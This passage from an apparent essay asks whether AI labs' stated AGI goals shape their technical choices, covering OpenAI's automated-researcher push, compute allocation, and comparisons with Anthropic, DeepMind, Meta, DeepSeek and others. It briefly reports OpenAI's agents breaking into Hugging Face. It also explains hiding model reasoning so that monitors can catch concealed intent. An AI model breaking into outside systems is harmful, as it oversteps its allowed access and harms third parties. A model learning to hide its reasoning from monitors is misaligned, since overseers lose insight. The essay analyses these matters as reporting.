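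The automated researcher is a much more useful goal for directing technical work. Altman and Pachocki expect AI that does AI research to determine the pace of progress within a few years, and they think human researchers will need its help to solve alignment. OpenAI had already begun to reorganise around this goal. In March, *OpenAI is throwing everything into building a fully automated researcher* (Heaven, 2026) reported that the company was calling it the "North Star" of its research for the next few years, and that it would bring together separate work on reasoning models and agents.

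In October 2025, OpenAI set dates for the goal, saying it planned to have an AI "research intern" by September 2026 and a full researcher by March 2028. Altman called the earlier date only "plausible", according to Engadget's *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern*.

OpenAI has kept the 2028 date but changed the goal attached to it. In October 2025 Pachocki described a fully autonomous system that could run independent research projects. In the June plan, he and Altman wrote that AI systems might be doing "a significant fraction" of OpenAI's research by then, alongside its own researchers. In September 2026 the company described a researcher that works under human supervision. OpenAI may have become more cautious about autonomy. Still, a target the company can redefine puts less pressure on its technical agenda than a fixed one.

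### The research intern

OpenAI announced on 6 September 2026 that it had met the intern target. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) counts a system as an intern if it can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The company set the target, wrote the definition and took the measurements itself.

OpenAI calculated that in mid-August its research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* explains that OpenAI counted agent-workdays by adding up the hours its coding agents ran, including agents started by other agents, and dividing by eight. For each eight-hour day of human work, agents ran for 24.8 hours. A researcher who left a single agent running day and night would have almost the same ratio.

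Running time is a poor measure of results. An agent that spends six hours on a dead end adds as much to the total as one that spends six hours fixing a serious bug. In *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'*, Kahn (2026) described the figure as more than three days of research output for each human day, a stronger claim than OpenAI made. OpenAI also counts everyone in its research organisation as a researcher, including managers and people who build infrastructure.

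Other figures in the same post better show what the agents can do. Over the previous six months, more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. The agents mostly wrote code, solved technical problems and monitored training runs, and high-level planning made up a minimal fraction of what they wrote. The number of experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August, but OpenAI noted that its computing power had also grown a lot. People still chose the research priorities and judged the results.

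The spending is better evidence of OpenAI's priorities than the running time. At the prices OpenAI charges outside developers, the median researcher was using more than $600 of agent time a day, and the heaviest tenth were using more than $7,000. Over 250 working days, that comes to more than $150,000 and $1.75 million a person. These amounts overstate OpenAI's costs, since its prices include a margin. But if OpenAI was short of chips, as Brockman says it has been for years, they are roughly the revenue it gave up by not selling the same computing to customers.

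### Self-improvement before mathematics

OpenAI published Pachocki's essay *An Alien Mind* on the same day as these figures. Pachocki wrote that OpenAI could make its models better at mathematics research "with additional focus", but had chosen not to prioritise this "because of the urgency we feel about RSI and automated alignment research". RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems.

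Most evidence about a lab's motives requires some guessing, but here the head of OpenAI's research named two lines of work, said which came first and explained why. He was writing about a current decision, so he didn't have to reconstruct old motives. He also admitted that his models were worse at something than they could have been, and companies rarely make such admissions to impress people.

The ranking makes sense if the aim is general ability and research can be automated. Suppose a lab completes ten projects a year. If it spends a year on automation instead, and can then complete 30 a year, it will have finished 30 projects after two years instead of 20. It could then return to mathematics and work much faster. The plan fails if the lab completes fewer than 20 projects a year after automating, or if it can't control the systems it has built.

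This goal is narrower than AGI as most people define it. Pachocki argued that an AI system can be very useful or very dangerous without matching all human abilities, as long as it exceeds enough of them. A lab that followed Burnell and colleagues' profile of human faculties would work on its model's weakest abilities, whereas OpenAI is working on the abilities that help with AI research. The programmer and writer Simon Willison (2026) noticed the change in vocabulary and remarked of recursive self-improvement, "I think it's their new AGI."

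Pachocki's statement leaves open where the urgency comes from. Elsewhere in the essay he wrote that OpenAI focuses on self-improvement because it is "the only way to remain at the frontier of AI research". He said he did not think the whole field should speed up in this way, and he hoped voluntary slowdowns would become common. Responding to Pachocki, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz argued that competition pushes labs towards self-improvement and away from mathematics, when he would prefer the reverse. On this view, competition drives OpenAI more than the goal of AGI does. But Pachocki wants OpenAI to be at the frontier partly because he thinks this lets it influence the effects of AGI, the same reason OpenAI gave in its Charter. The two explanations are therefore hard to separate, even in one person's thinking.

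Sales could also explain this ranking. Few customers will pay for a model that is better at research mathematics, while many will pay for one that is better at programming, and AI research consists largely of programming. A company that cared only about sales might therefore have ranked the projects in the same order. Pachocki's statement is strong evidence that OpenAI's research organisation uses a goal to rank projects, but weaker evidence that OpenAI would put that goal ahead of something customers badly wanted.

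If one of OpenAI's models proved a famous conjecture, that would not by itself contradict Pachocki. He said that more focus on mathematics would bring more progress, not that OpenAI had stopped working on it. Training a model to reason through long problems and check its work helps with both proofs and AI research, so mathematical ability could improve a great deal without being the priority. A proof would be evidence against his account only if OpenAI had moved substantial training effort from self-improvement to mathematics to get it. But a proof would suggest that OpenAI was giving up less than it seemed by putting mathematics second.

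### What ChatGPT changed

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 as a free research preview, and a million people signed up within five days. In an interview that Versolexis transcribed, Brockman recalls his team asking how much computing power to buy after the launch. He answered, "All of it." Sutskever had asked for far more chips in 2017 because he thought they would help researchers find the missing ideas for AGI, but after ChatGPT's release OpenAI also needed them for its customers.

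The launch also gave every lab a commercial reason to build large language models, whatever had first led OpenAI to build them. Epoch AI notes that language models soon had hundreds of millions of users and billions of dollars in revenue, and that investors paid for a huge expansion of computing. Nvidia's AI-related sales more than quadrupled in 2023.

Chip shortages began to limit what OpenAI could sell. In August 2025, soon after the release of GPT-5, Altman told reporters that the company had better models but lacked the capacity to offer them (Fortune, 2025). Two months later he said that OpenAI had prototypes but no complete system much more advanced than its public ones. The two remarks are hard to reconcile unless the models he meant in August were unfinished or only slightly better.

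OpenAI responded by ordering far more capacity. By October 2025 it had committed to about $1.4 trillion of infrastructure, with roughly 30 gigawatts of computing capacity, and Altman said it would eventually need hundreds of billions of dollars in annual revenue to sustain its plans. These commitments make the goal of AGI depend on revenue from the product. A lab that believes AGI requires enormous computing power has to find someone to pay for it, and OpenAI's donors and early investors could not cover bills of that size.

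By December 2026, OpenAI had passed 100 million paying ChatGPT users, according to Huxiu's *OpenAI被困在增长里* (2026), but its revenue had been running at about $50 billion a year for two months. In October it had expected at least $70 billion by the end of the year. The Wall Street Journal partly blames the shortfall on the poor reception of the company's newest model, according to Forlini's *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut* (2026). OpenAI expected to use up $45 billion of cash in 2026, although a person familiar with its finances told Forlini that it had $130 billion on its balance sheet. Landymore's *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (2026) puts its operating loss for the latest quarter at $13.5 billion.

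OpenAI also plans to sell shares to the public. It announced on 8 June that it had filed confidential paperwork but might wait, because some things it wanted to do were "likely easier as a private company". In ABC News' *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO* (2026), chief financial officer Sarah Friar says public markets are attractive because they are much bigger than private ones, which matters "if you believe compute is a competitive advantage". Dina's *OpenAI eyes a private round at a $1.5tn valuation* (2026) reports that in September Altman called it "an ill-advised moment to go public". EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026) reports that the company has since cut its private fundraising target from $30 billion to $20 billion because investors were less interested than it expected.

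### The AGI clause

For several years, OpenAI's most important contract attached direct financial consequences to achieving AGI. Microsoft could use and sell OpenAI's technology, but only until OpenAI achieved AGI. This limit was meant to stop one company from owning a technology that OpenAI thought should benefit everybody.

A clause like this needs a definition that lawyers can apply, and the Charter's is too vague. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) follows the attempts to supply one. In December 2024, The Information reported that under an agreement from the previous year, OpenAI would achieve AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum profits due to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. Under that definition, a brilliant system that lost money would not count as AGI, while a lab could reach AGI by selling enough ordinary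 software. A company that set its priorities by the contract would therefore have no reason to choose the goal over the product.

In October 2025 OpenAI and Microsoft agreed that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI, and that OpenAI would keep paying Microsoft a share of its revenue until the panel did so. The share was reportedly 20 percent, so with annual revenue of $50 billion, OpenAI could have saved as much as $10 billion a year if the panel verified AGI. Microsoft would have had an equally strong reason to argue that AGI had not arrived.

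The AGI clause is now gone. OpenAI (2026) announced the current agreement with Microsoft on 27 April 2026. Under it, OpenAI's payments to Microsoft continue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", up to a fixed total. Microsoft keeps its licence to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, but OpenAI can now license them to other companies too and sell through any cloud provider. The Decoder also concluded that the clause had disappeared.

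OpenAI aims to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028. If it succeeds, Microsoft will still have rights to its models for more than four years after that, which the original clause was meant to prevent. OpenAI gave up this protection in exchange for more places to sell its products and terms that are easier to explain to investors, which looks like a commercial priority. However, there is little sign that the clause ever affected which models OpenAI trained, so its removal is better evidence of how the company does business than of its technical agenda.

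### Who gets the computing power

How OpenAI divides its computing between research and customers is a more direct test of its priorities. Epoch AI estimated that in 2024 the company spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development, including training, and about $1.8 billion on running models for users. The estimate is based on figures that OpenAI had shared with investors and that journalists had seen. OpenAI's revenue that year was around $3.7 billion, less than its estimated spending on computing for research and development.

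Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that OpenAI spent about $500 million, or 10 percent of the research total, on the final training runs of models it released. The rest paid for experiments, artificial training data, basic research and models that OpenAI never released. The small share for final runs isn't unique to OpenAI. Denain and Wu found that these runs took 23 percent of research computing at MiniMax and 12 percent at Z.ai, two much smaller Chinese companies.

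The balance then moved towards customers. In 2025 OpenAI divided its computing power roughly evenly between research and serving users, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). Epoch also reports that OpenAI committed to spending about $50 billion on computing in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget. That implies about $17 billion in 2025, or a little over $8 billion for each use. On these rough numbers, computing for research grew by about two thirds in a year, while computing for users more than quadrupled.

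Customers therefore got most of the new capacity, but the total grew fast enough that researchers still had at least as much as before. The products seem to have made more research possible, at least while investors were willing to cover the losses. OpenAI itself argues that growth pays for research, infrastructure and safety, and that better technology brings more growth.

The split is an imperfect measure of motive. Research and development includes work on cheaper models, better voices and other things that matter mainly to users. Serving users can also help research, because OpenAI learns from how people use its systems. The 2024 figures also exclude the computers Microsoft used to run OpenAI's models for its own products. The safest conclusion is that OpenAI gives research far more computing than its current customers could justify, but that serving those customers has taken a growing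 share.

### A message to investors?

OpenAI published its plan on the same day it announced its confidential paperwork for a share offering. It had announced the dates for the research intern and the automated researcher on 28 October 2025, the day it finished reorganising into a company that could more easily raise money. A sceptic could conclude from this timing that the automated researcher is mostly a story for investors. A company that loses billions of dollars needs to explain why its future will be very different from its present, and self-improving AI is one of the most dramatic explanations it could give.

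OpenAI has used the research figures for marketing. In a post aimed at businesses, it cited the 3.1 agent-workdays as an example of how more capable models make more work worth doing, and said its pricing lets customers spend more as they find more value.

But the timing doesn't show that the plan is insincere, because a company about to sell shares has to tell people its plans either way. Parts of the plan are also strange for a sales pitch. Altman and Pachocki proposed an international organisation that could slow down frontier development, and in September Pachocki wrote that no lab had solved alignment well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. These warnings might impress some investors by making the technology sound powerful, but they also invite regulation. OpenAI's heavy internal use of agents is even harder to explain as marketing, because the company could have told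 the same story with a fraction of the computing.

The automated researcher and the commercial products also rely on much of the same technology. OpenAI's researchers use Codex, the coding agent that the company also sells. A researcher whose training run has crashed and a bank whose payment system has broken both want an agent that can read unfamiliar code, find the fault, test a repair and keep going for hours without help. According to OpenAI, 70 percent of Codex users had given it a task that would take a person more than an hour by May 2026, and the share giving it tasks of more than eight hours was growing fastest, from a low base. In September, OpenAI cited demand for Codex when it argued for a valuation of at least $1.5 trillion.

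Most of what OpenAI has done since 2025 fits both motives. A lab trying to automate AI research would train models to write software, work for longer and coordinate with other agents, and so would a company trying to catch up with Anthropic, whose third-quarter revenue Huxiu puts at 1.7 times OpenAI's. The Information described an automated researcher as a longstanding "holy grail" for companies like OpenAI, and the idea predates the market for coding agents. But that market now gives OpenAI a commercial reason to pursue the idea, whether or not anyone there believes in it.

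### Where the motives diverge

The informative decisions are those where the goal and the product called for different things, and they have gone both ways.

In July 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to a new team, Superalignment, that would work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people. No customer was asking for this, and it made sense only if such systems were coming. Fortune (2024) reported that OpenAI never kept the promise. Jan Leike, who led the team with Sutskever, resigned in May 2024 and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Five people familiar with the team's work supported his account that it struggled to get computing power. But OpenAI spent far more that year on computing for research than on serving users, so some of the computing power his team lacked probably went to research on making models more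 capable rather than to products.

The product most clearly took priority in December 2025, when Altman declared a "code red" to improve ChatGPT after Google released a strong new model, Gemini 3. The Wall Street Journal reported that he wanted ChatGPT to be faster, more reliable and more personal, and was delaying work on advertising, shopping and health agents, and a personal assistant called Pulse. The Journal later reported that he had told staff to pause side projects such as Sora, the company's video generator, for eight weeks. It interpreted this as Altman taking sides in a long disagreement inside OpenAI over whether to focus on pleasing ordinary users or doing ambitious research. Most of the projects he reportedly delayed were also products, though, and by March OpenAI was calling the automated researcher its North Star. The code red changed the order of work for a while but does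 not seem to have changed the research target.

OpenAI's later treatment of Sora, by contrast, suggests that the goal sets priorities. Brockman said in an interview, summarised in Machine Heart's *What Is OpenAI Racing to Achieve Under Compute Constraints?*, that OpenAI had moved Sora's computing power to reasoning models. He said the company had narrowed its top priorities to a personal assistant and an agent that can solve hard problems for users, and lacked the computing power to support both properly. Taking chips from a well-known consumer product to improve reasoning is consistent with pursuing AGI. But a company would also do this if videos were expensive to make and businesses paid more for agents, so the case is only moderately good evidence.

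Advertising is easier to interpret, because OpenAI turned to it out of a need for money. In October 2025 Altman said that OpenAI had no plans for a business model based on advertising, but the company began testing advertisements in ChatGPT early the next year. By December 2026 they were bringing in about $3 billion a year, roughly 6 percent of OpenAI's revenue. Advertising contributes to automating AI research only by helping to pay for it.

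Pachocki gave an example of research shaping a product. When OpenAI released o1-preview, its first reasoning model, it hid the model's written reasoning from users. He wrote that the main purpose was to let researchers keep using the reasoning to spot bad intentions. If users could read every step, OpenAI would have to train the model to keep those steps polite and presentable, and the model might learn to hide what it was doing. Pachocki acknowledged that a secondary reason was to stop competitors from training their own models on the reasoning. Because hiding the reasoning served both the research and the business, OpenAI did not have to choose between them.

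After its agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. In August, early signs that its new Astra model might have critical hacking abilities led to tighter restrictions. The computing power that OpenAI gave to Astra-class models in the training work it analysed fell by a further 59 percent in a week. Researchers quickly moved to other models, and that work offset about 85 percent of the reduction. Safety concerns changed which model the researchers worked on but hardly reduced the amount of training. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, three days before it published these figures.

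GPT-6.2 may show that putting research abilities first makes a model harder to use. OpenAI released it on 17 November 2026, and several early testers disliked it, including one who found it almost unusable for really complex tasks. Huxiu reports that Altman called the model very smart that day but conceded that OpenAI had a lot of work to do to make its models easier to use and collaborate with. A lab that measures success by how well a model does research could easily produce such a model, because its researchers are experts who will put up with an awkward assistant if it solves their problem. Customers can switch to Anthropic or Google. But companies that care only about customers also release bad products, and nothing in Altman's remark suggests that OpenAI deliberately put intelligence ahead of ease of use.

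## Do labs with different stated goals build different models?

Comparing OpenAI with other labs gives a rough idea of what it might have built without the goal of AGI, which its own history cannot show. The other labs also train large language models, but their leaders give quite different reasons. Some want AGI, some avoid the term, and some mainly want to sell software to banks. If a lab's goal determines its technical work, the labs' models should differ in ways that match these reasons.

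### Anthropic's "powerful AI"

Dario Amodei and other former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021. In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei wrote that the term AGI had gathered "sci-fi baggage and hype", and he prefers "powerful AI". He uses this term for a model that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, can use a computer as a remote employee would, and can work alone for days or weeks. The model would not need a body, and its owner could run millions of copies of it.

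A lab that took this definition literally would work on programming, science and long tasks, and would have little use for a video generator. Anthropic did something close to this. By the end of 2025 it had released no image or video generator, while OpenAI and Google had released both. But a company with few chips and mostly business customers might have made the same choice whatever its goal.

Anthropic justifies building frontier models, the most capable of their time, on safety grounds. Its *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023) argues that some dangers appear only in very capable models, so researchers need such models to study them. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) adds that not building AI would deprive people of its benefits or leave it to authoritarian governments. He hopes that a careful company can succeed commercially and push its competitors into a "race to the top" on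 safety. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he argues that the size of the risk depends on the choices of the people who build AI.

If this reasoning is right, Anthropic's models should resemble those of other labs. A lab that wants to study and influence the frontier has to keep up with it, whatever methods its competitors use. The safety goal should instead affect what the lab does with its models and when it releases them. Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and used it for safety research instead of selling it. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November, and Claude followed in March 2023. The delay was a real sacrifice, but Anthropic didn't know how large, because nobody knew in early 2022 how popular chatbots would be.

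Anthropic's main commercial bet is programming. Software development made up more than a third of Claude's use in 2025, according to eWeek's *Anthropic's AI Usage Study*. Businesses pay well for programming, AI research consists largely of it, and software can check the results automatically, which suits reinforcement learning. TechCrunch reported in April 2023 that Anthropic was telling investors that the companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 might be too far ahead for anyone to catch. Well before coding agents were a large business, therefore, Anthropic expected an early lead to compound, though it was also asking those investors for money.

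Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was $16.3 billion, up from $1.2 billion a year earlier, according to *Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026). The company's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed before selling shares to the public, gives its legal purpose as "the responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI" for humanity's long-term benefit. Anthropic must balance this purpose against its shareholders' financial interests. It also warned investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", according to *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026).

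Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes from the filing that Anthropic's business plan centres on "closing the loop", meaning recursive self-improvement, and that the company expects to lose to its rivals if it fails to achieve this. Six weeks earlier, Amodei had written that recursive self-improvement should be pursued "very carefully, if at all". He had also called for companies to slow down together, but Mowshowitz reads the filing as ruling out slowing down alone. OpenAI's chief scientist likewise wants coordinated slowdowns while prioritising self-improvement to stay at the frontier. The two labs disagree about whether "AGI" is a useful term, but they have nearly the same research target, and both cite competition as a reason.

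### How much research Claude leads

In September 2026 Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26 percent of its AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 percent in February. The Chinese technology site IT之家 described the method in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). Anthropic sampled about 15,000 tasks from its internal work records, Slack messages and other documents for July, and sorted them into a hierarchy of 542 categories. Claude then investigated how staff carried out each kind of task, and a separate Claude model graded how automated it was.

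The grades come from an Epoch AI scale that runs from no AI involvement to full autonomy. One step below full autonomy, AI does most of a task from a high-level instruction while people supervise. Claude did none of the measured work fully autonomously, but was graded as having at least "collaborated" on more than 90 percent of it.

This is a better measure of automation than OpenAI's agent-workdays, which counted only running time. But Claude graded its own model family's contribution, and a small change in what counts as leading could move the figure a lot. The share also doesn't measure how much faster research goes. If the 26 percent were a share of working time and Claude did that part instantly, the other 74 percent would still take as long as before, so research would go only $1/0.74 \approx 1.35$ times faster. The real gain could be larger, since Claude also helps with most of the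 rest.

Researchers disagree about how much a given gain in productivity would speed up overall progress. Anthropic observed a gain that was reportedly fourfold, and estimated that doubling the pace of progress this way would take a gain about ten times larger. Redwood Research, in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, doubts that the fourfold gain was real and guesses that making researchers work about five times faster would be enough to double the pace.

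Outsiders have had little chance to find out whether labs with different goals build different models. METR, an independent evaluator, had unusually close access to Anthropic for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying the details could help other developers. METR also said that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. As CSET's *When AI Builds AI* points out, knowledge of research automation depends almost entirely on what companies choose to release.

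Other evidence at least suggests the same. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that in 2024 AI systems reproduced about 20 percent of the results in CORE-Bench, a test based on published papers and their code, and that fifteen months later they could reproduce nearly all of them. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes a harder internal test, in which Claude chose the next step at difficult points in real research sessions. Its score against human researchers' choices rose from 51 percent in November 2025 to 64 percent in April 2026. In Axios's *Behind the Curtain* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark put the chance of a model fully training its successor by the end of 2028 at more than 60 percent.

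Wheatley (2026) reports in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* that Anthropic published the 26 percent figure so that governments and the public could follow the pace of AI development. Few customers need such a figure, so the decision to measure it reflects the company's beliefs about advanced AI more clearly than its coding products do. Although Anthropic's stated reason for frontier work is safety, the same release shows that only about 6 percent of the computing power it used for AI research and development during one week in July went to safety research. Anthropic calls this a conservative estimate, because it excludes work that improves both safety and capability, and safety experiments often need less computing than training does.

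In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) is sceptical of Amodei's call for a slowdown because Anthropic was ahead of its competitors commercially when he made it. That is a reason to be cautious about the company's motives, but a leading company also gives up more than its competitors by slowing down.

### World models at Google DeepMind

DeepMind has aimed at AGI since 2010. Google merged it with its other main AI group, Google Brain, in April 2023, five months after ChatGPT appeared. The combined lab kept the goal. In *Taking a responsible path to AGI* (2025), it described AGI as AI at least as capable as people at most cognitive tasks, and wrote that AGI could arrive within years.

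Its main model, Gemini, learned from text, images, audio and video together from the start. In *Our vision for building a universal AI assistant* (2025), Demis Hassabis, who leads the lab, wrote that he wanted to extend Gemini into a world model, a system that predicts how its surroundings will change in response to actions. It estimates

$$p(x_{t+1} \mid x_1,\ldots,x_t,\; a_1,\ldots,a_t),$$

where $x_t$ is what the system observes at time $t$, such as a frame of video, and $a_t$ is the action it takes. This is the prediction task of a language model with video in place of text and actions added.

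Such a model is hard to train because most online videos come without a record of anyone's actions. In *Genie* (2024), Bruce and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained one without such records, using about 30,000 hours of video of simple platform games. One network compared successive frames and summarised the change by choosing one of eight codes. Another predicted the next frame from the code and the earlier frames. Because there were only eight codes, each came to represent a consistent action, such as jumping or moving left. A person could then play inside the model by choosing codes.

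By August 2025 Genie 3 could turn a written description into a world that a user could explore for a few minutes at 24 frames per second. Google DeepMind called world models "a key stepping stone on the path to AGI" because agents could train in an unlimited range of simulated worlds. DeepMind had begun with 49 Atari games. Training agents in many worlds follows naturally from Legg and Hutter's definition of intelligence as success in many environments. Few other current projects at large labs can be traced so clearly to an early definition of AGI.

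But companies also build world models for commercial reasons. Wayve, a British self-driving company, built one in 2023 to simulate roads, and Nvidia released a family of them in 2025 for developers of robots and cars. Google owns YouTube, so it has a huge supply of video and a use for tools that generate more. OpenAI gave a similar AGI rationale for its video model Sora in 2024, but later moved Sora's computing power to reasoning models. The same goal led Google to expand this work and OpenAI to cut it, perhaps because Google had the resources for both world models and reasoning models.

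### Meta before and after its change of goal

Meta built language models before its leaders made general intelligence a company-wide goal, and it kept most of its business, data and chips afterwards, so its earlier and later models can be compared.

Researchers at FAIR, Meta's research lab, released the first Llama model in February 2023. They wanted strong models that needed little computing power to run and were trained only on public data. Their chief scientist, Yann LeCun, was already arguing that language models would not lead to human-level intelligence, so the work on Llama did not depend on his theory of how to reach it. In January 2024, Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, announced that the company would build general intelligence and expected to own 350,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips by the end of the year.

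Meta ordered many of these chips because of competition with TikTok, before it adopted the goal of artificial general intelligence. Zuckerberg told the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel in April 2024 that Meta had needed chips to recommend short videos and had ordered twice as many as it needed, so that it would not fall behind on the next new thing. When Meta placed the order, he did not know that the next thing would be large language models.

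Llama 4 disappointed many developers in April 2025. Two months later Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49 percent of the data company Scale AI and hired its chief executive, Alexandr Wang, to run a new group, Meta Superintelligence Labs. In a July letter, *Personal Superintelligence*, Zuckerberg wrote that he wanted to help individuals pursue their own aims, and contrasted this with labs that hoped to automate all valuable work. He also wrote that Meta would be careful about which models it released openly.

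The group's first model, Muse Spark, came out in April 2026. Like its competitors' models, it accepts text and images, reasons before answering and uses tools. Meta kept its weights private. The new goal came with more money, new leaders and less openness, but the approach to building the model remained conventional. Even the spending is hard to attribute to the goal, because Llama 4's poor reception gave Meta a competitive reason to start again.

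LeCun left Meta at the end of 2025 to found Advanced Machine Intelligence (AMI). He told the Financial Times that some people at Meta would have preferred that he not say publicly that language models were a dead end for superintelligence.

### The same recipe in China and Europe

Liang Wenfeng founded the Chinese lab DeepSeek in 2023 with money from his hedge fund, and has consistently said that the lab's goal is AGI. He told the Chinese business outlet 36Kr in July 2024 that DeepSeek had no immediate plans to raise money, and that its problem was access to advanced chips. He named mathematics and code, multimodal models, and natural language as the lab's three bets. He considered mathematics and code a good testing ground for AGI because, like Go, they are closed systems in which a machine can check its own answers.

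This is unusually good evidence that the goal shaped a technical choice, because Liang gave the reason two months before OpenAI released o1 and six months before DeepSeek published R1, which learned to reason from such answers. He also didn't have a large business to protect.

Scarce chips shaped DeepSeek's other important bet, efficiency. When a transformer writes a token, it needs the keys and values of all the earlier ones, and storing them uses a lot of memory. DeepSeek's multi-head latent attention stores a short summary instead:

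$$c_t = W_{\text{down}}\,h_t, \qquad k_t = W_K\,c_t, \qquad v_t = W_V\,c_t$$

Here $h_t$ is the network's representation of token $t$, and the $W$s are learned tables of numbers. The model keeps only the summary $c_t$ and can recover the key $k_t$ and value $v_t$ from it. In DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, each layer stores 576 numbers per token, including 64 for the token's position. A standard design of the same size would store 32,768.

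Moonshot, founded in Beijing in 2023 by Yang Zhilin, also aims at AGI. It first focused on long inputs. In October 2023 its chatbot Kimi could read about 200,000 Chinese characters at once, and Yang argued that much longer inputs were a step towards general intelligence. Customers with long contracts and reports also wanted this capability. By July 2025 Moonshot had turned to agents with Kimi K2, whose design closely follows DeepSeek-V3, according to its technical report.

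Mistral, a French company, does not share the goal of building AGI. Its chief executive, Arthur Mensch, told The New York Times in 2024 that "the whole AGI rhetoric is about creating God", and that he did not believe in AGI or God. Mistral sells models that businesses and governments can adapt and run themselves. Yet its largest model of 2025 is nearly the same size as DeepSeek's and has the same kind of structure.

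| Model | Developer's goal | Released | Total weights | Weights used per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | AGI | December 2024 | 671 billion | 37 billion |
| Kimi K2 | AGI | July 2025 | 1 trillion | 32 billion |
| Mistral Large 3 | Adaptable models for customers | December 2025 | 675 billion | 41 billion |

Cohere, a Canadian company, has even less interest in AGI. Nick Frosst, one of its co-founders, told The New York Times in 2025 that current technology was not sufficient for AGI. Cohere sells to businesses that want to keep their data private. Its Command A model, released in March 2025, reflects those customers' needs in its size, its 23 languages and its emphasis on citing company documents. The model has 111 billion weights and can run on two GPUs. To build it, Cohere trained separate specialist models in areas such as code, mathematics and document search, merged their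 weights into one model, and refined the result with preference training.

Ai2 is a nonprofit research institute that Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen set up in 2014. It releases its Olmo models with their training data, code and intermediate versions so that other scientists can study how the models develop. It can therefore offer a tool that finds passages in the training data that match a model's answer word for word. DeepSeek and Moonshot release their weights but not their training data, so outsiders cannot build the same tool for their models.

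All these labs adopted reasoning training within about 14 months of o1. Ai2 named the method "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards" in November 2024, two months before DeepSeek published R1. Anthropic followed in February 2025, Mistral in June and Cohere in August. Mistral reported that its first reasoning model answered 74 percent of the questions on the AIME mathematics contest correctly on the first attempt, up from 27 percent before reinforcement learning. Mistral evidently did not need to believe in AGI to want or achieve this improvement.

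| Lab | Stated goal | Main technical bets | Main source of money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | "Powerful AI", built safely | Coding, long-running agents, research automation, safety research | Business customers, investors |
| Google DeepMind | AGI | Multimodal models, world models, AI for science | Google |
| Meta | Personal superintelligence | Multimodal reasoning models for its own apps | Advertising |
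| DeepSeek | AGI | Efficient models, checkable reasoning, open weights | A hedge fund, at first |
| Moonshot | AGI | Long inputs, then agents with open weights | Investors, customers |
| Cohere | Useful AI for businesses | Private deployment, document search, many languages | Business customers, investors |
| Mistral | AI that customers control | Efficient and adaptable models, many with open weights | Business customers, investors |
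| Ai2 | Open science | Models with public data and code | Donations, grants |

### Where the goals seem to matter

The labs differ more in what they do beyond their shared training recipe. Anthropic and OpenAI have made research automation a company-wide target. Google DeepMind has also worked on it, and reported in 2025 that its AlphaEvolve system had found a way to cut Gemini's training time by 1 percent. Cohere and Mistral sell coding tools but have not organised their companies around automating their own research. However, Ai2 released a system in 2025 that designed and ran its own computer experiments, so a lab can be interested in automating science without pursuing AGI. The aim of using automated research to build the next, more powerful model is more common among labs racing towards advanced AI.

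A lab's stated goal is less closely tied to whether it builds world models. Google DeepMind and LeCun's AMI pursue them as a route to general intelligence, but Nvidia and Wayve develop them to help sell chips and self-driving cars. Anthropic, which expects transformative AI soon, has published no comparable project.

The labs differ most clearly in how willing they are to delay revenue. Ilya Sutskever founded Safe Superintelligence after leaving OpenAI in 2024 and said that its first product would be a safe superintelligence. The company raised $3 billion within a year without selling anything. DeepSeek gave away its best models and did little to market them, while Cohere and Mistral looked for paying customers from early on. But how long a lab can wait depends on its funding as well as its goals, and investors who expect AGI to be worth trillions of dollars will fund a company for longer.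 In that case the goal affects the work through the investors, even if researchers never consider it.

Whether a lab releases its weights does not depend on whether it aims to build AGI. DeepSeek and OpenAI both do, but DeepSeek releases its weights while OpenAI keeps its best models private. Ai2 has no AGI mission and is more open than either. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told 36Kr that a closed model gives a company only a temporary lead, and that publishing helps attract talented people.

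### LeCun's case against language models

The goal of AGI does not determine the method, because people who share that goal disagree about language models. LeCun has wanted to build human-level machines for decades (he dislikes the word "general" because he considers human intelligence specialised), but he thinks most of the industry is taking the wrong approach.

His best-known argument is about errors. Suppose that each token has a probability $e$ of taking an answer off course, that the errors are independent, and that the model can never recover. The probability that an answer of $n$ tokens is correct is then

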